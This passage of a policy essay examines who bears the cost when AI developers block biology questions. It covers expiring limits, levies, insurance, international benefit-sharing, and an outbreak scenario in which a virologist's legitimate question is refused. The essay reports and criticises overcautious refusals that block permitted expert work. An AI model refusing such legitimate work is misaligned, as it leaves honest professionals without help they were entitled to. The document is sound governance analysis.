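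Scientists would also lose some control. They would have to show unpublished ideas to strangers, perhaps at a company with its own plans in drug discovery, and they couldn't follow up a surprising answer immediately. A contract would have to leave the rights to the results with whoever sent the question, to avoid a dispute like the one over patents on shared flu viruses.

### Limits that expire

Fable's block on virology has no end date. If it had one, Anthropic would have to publish new reasons for the limit by then or relax it. Anthropic would pay for the review, which would mainly benefit professionals whose subjects Fable blocks by design.

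The closest published proposal is Kembery and Reed (2024), *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, which recommends that each developer adopt a Responsible Access Policy, a public procedure for deciding which groups get which kind of access. The policy would commit the developer to review its decisions regularly, including refusals. For any major decision, the developer might also write down what would have to change for it to decide differently. A biologist who was refused access could then see whether she was waiting for a better classifier, a vetting system or something else.

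Under Kembery and Reed's rules, a developer would need a safety case, a reasoned argument backed by evidence, before it gave anyone a new kind of access, but it could keep a limit without one. They don't propose an expiry date for limits. With one, the developer would have to justify keeping a limit as well as opening access.

A limit with an expiry date might lapse because staff were busy or because a company under commercial pressure found it convenient. An expired limit should therefore be replaced by the next mildest form of control, such as vetted access. Decisions to withhold a model's weights should not expire, since a developer can't reverse a mistaken release.

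### A levy or insurance

None of these changes would repay people for what they have already lost. Suppose that limits cost a million specialists $500 a year each, as in the earlier example, and that frontier developers have a combined revenue of $100 billion a year. A 0.5% levy on that revenue would raise the $500 million needed to compensate the specialists. Developers would pay the levy at first but would probably pass some of the cost on to customers.

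A levy with a discount for good audit results could reward careful developers. But it would collect almost nothing from a developer that gives its model away, however dangerous the model is. If the levy were high enough to matter, it would give an advantage to the least careful companies.

Insurance could cover the liabilities that come with trusted access. If 2,000 laboratories joined a scheme and one in 1,000 caused a $2 million claim each year, the expected cost would be $4 million a year, or $2,000 per laboratory. A levy could pay the premiums of the poorest laboratories. But no insurer could cover an engineered pandemic, so the scheme would need a cap on payouts, and governments would in effect carry the risk above it. No developer seems to have tried either the insurance or the levy for blocked users.

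Proposals for sharing AI profits are more ambitious but less useful here. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, discusses the Windfall Clause, a promise by companies to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold, perhaps a noticeable fraction of the world's output. A biologist who loses work this year would get nothing from it. OpenAI once capped investors' returns in a similar spirit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap.

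Lower prices for poor countries would help more people sooner. In January 2025, a ChatGPT subscription at $20 a month cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Dennis and colleagues note that no leading developer had varied its prices by users' income, partly because people elsewhere could disguise their location to get the discount. A lower price would also not help a user whose question the classifier blocks.

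### Trading restraint for benefits

Governments could bargain over limits as they did over flu samples. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, combines sharing AI's economic gains and transferring technology and skills with stopping the spread of dangerous capabilities. Poorer countries would accept limits on that spread and get a share of the gains, technology and skills in return.

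Several proposals apply the idea to AI's most powerful systems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests an agreement on advanced chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with an international agency to monitor AI rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances everywhere while keeping current, safe uses available. That would be more equal than a halt in only some countries, though governments would still have to agree whether a model's help with viruses counts as safe.

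*Sharing the AI Windfall* considers why the United States might want to offer other states money or monitored access to its models, which could persuade them to join a coalition for safe development. The essay distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. A diagnostic test made with AI is clearly a benefit, whereas the ability to design new viruses would also give a state power over others.

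Leicht's proposal, in which countries host American data centres in return for guaranteed access, is more commercial. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he says a big data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build. A country that could offer a gigawatt of capacity in one to two years would therefore have a good basis for a deal, and should ask for the same access as the US commercial market. Asked whether any country had done this, Leicht said the United Arab Emirates could not ask for much, since persuading Washington to allow its data centres was hard enough.

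His plan could lighten the burden on rich allies, but a country that can't reliably power its hospitals has no spare electricity to offer. Guaranteeing equal access also means equal limits, so a classifier that blocks a virologist in Boston would block her counterpart abroad too.

Leicht would also reduce the need for limits by strengthening the world's defences, for example against biological threats. Governments would pay most of the cost, and honest users everywhere would gain.

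### Who would benefit-sharing serve?

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect benefit-sharing to strengthen the United States and China, which control most of what there is to share. They point out that poorer countries have often handed over genetic material without getting the resulting medical products, and that these countries gained little from promises to explore space for everyone's benefit. They suggest that India use the size of its market to demand better terms. Both later helped write the Oxford framework, so they object to badly designed sharing rather than to sharing itself.

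Dennis and colleagues raise a similar worry about coercion. A powerful state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. It could also wait until a country's public services depended on its models and then threaten to switch the models off, which is easy to imagine after the order of June 2026.

They also warn that sharing could let more people misuse strong models and lead more developers to race to build them and cut corners on safety. The harm could fall hardest on poor countries, which have fewer means to respond. They further argue that sharing may be unnecessary because AI is getting cheaper and spreading anyway. This is a good objection for everyday AI, but it doesn't apply to abilities that developers withhold on purpose.

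These objections apply to different kinds of sharing. Coercion is most likely with access that the provider can withdraw, and least likely with patches, vaccines, cash and trained staff, which the recipient keeps after a quarrel. The danger is greatest with chips and training methods, which a recipient could use to build a model without safeguards. Sharing finished results largely avoids both problems, but the recipient still depends on others for the next result. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with internet infrastructure and narrow tools for health, farming and public services, which carry little risk, while governments negotiate over the rest.

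### A virologist in an outbreak

Suppose a low-income country has 50 known cases of a new virus, and the number doubles every week. A virologist at the public laboratory has read the virus's genome and needs to know whether the antibody treatment the ministry has in stock still binds to its altered surface protein. Her question falls in Wybitul's high-risk category. Fable would pass it to a weaker model, which might also refuse.

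The waiting times below are invented, but the longest seems realistic, because Anthropic had a two-week target for its middle security tier and was missing it in late 2026.

| What she relies on | Wait | Known cases by then |
|---|---|---|
| Permission arranged before the outbreak | None | 50 |
| Experts who run the model for her | 2 days | about 61 |
| An appeal to someone who may consider her job | 3 days | about 67 |
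| A company's full application process | 4 weeks | 800 |

Her work would suit OpenAI's trusted access programme, whose approved uses include public health and treatments. But her laboratory would have to promise channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access and a named person to watch for insider threats. A small public laboratory may have none of these. Anthropic has offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world, but these gave biologists access only to its Opus models. If she had time, she could apply to the company's verification programme for life scientists.

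The closest existing help may be an OpenAI programme that gives selected developers and government health partners a specialised biology model, described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. OpenAI covers the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments*. The programme would serve her well if her ministry had joined before the outbreak.

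Neither published error rates nor an expiry date on the limit would help her this month. A levy could pay for the experts who run the model, and for the tests and treatment her patients need whatever the model answers. An international agreement would help if it promised assistance in an outbreak, but not if it promised only equal commercial access.

Without any of these arrangements, she would probably use an open-weight model. It might answer within minutes for a few cents, and she could check its prediction in the laboratory if she had the antibodies and could handle the virus safely. But she would be using a less capable model when she most needed a good one, and the developers' caution would have protected nobody from her, because she was never a danger.

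Emergency permission would need its own safeguards, because an attacker could invent an outbreak. WHO or a regional health agency could confirm that this outbreak was real. The developer could then unblock only questions about that virus, only for named staff, and keep a record of the questions. The permission would end after 30 days unless the agency confirmed that people were still falling ill.
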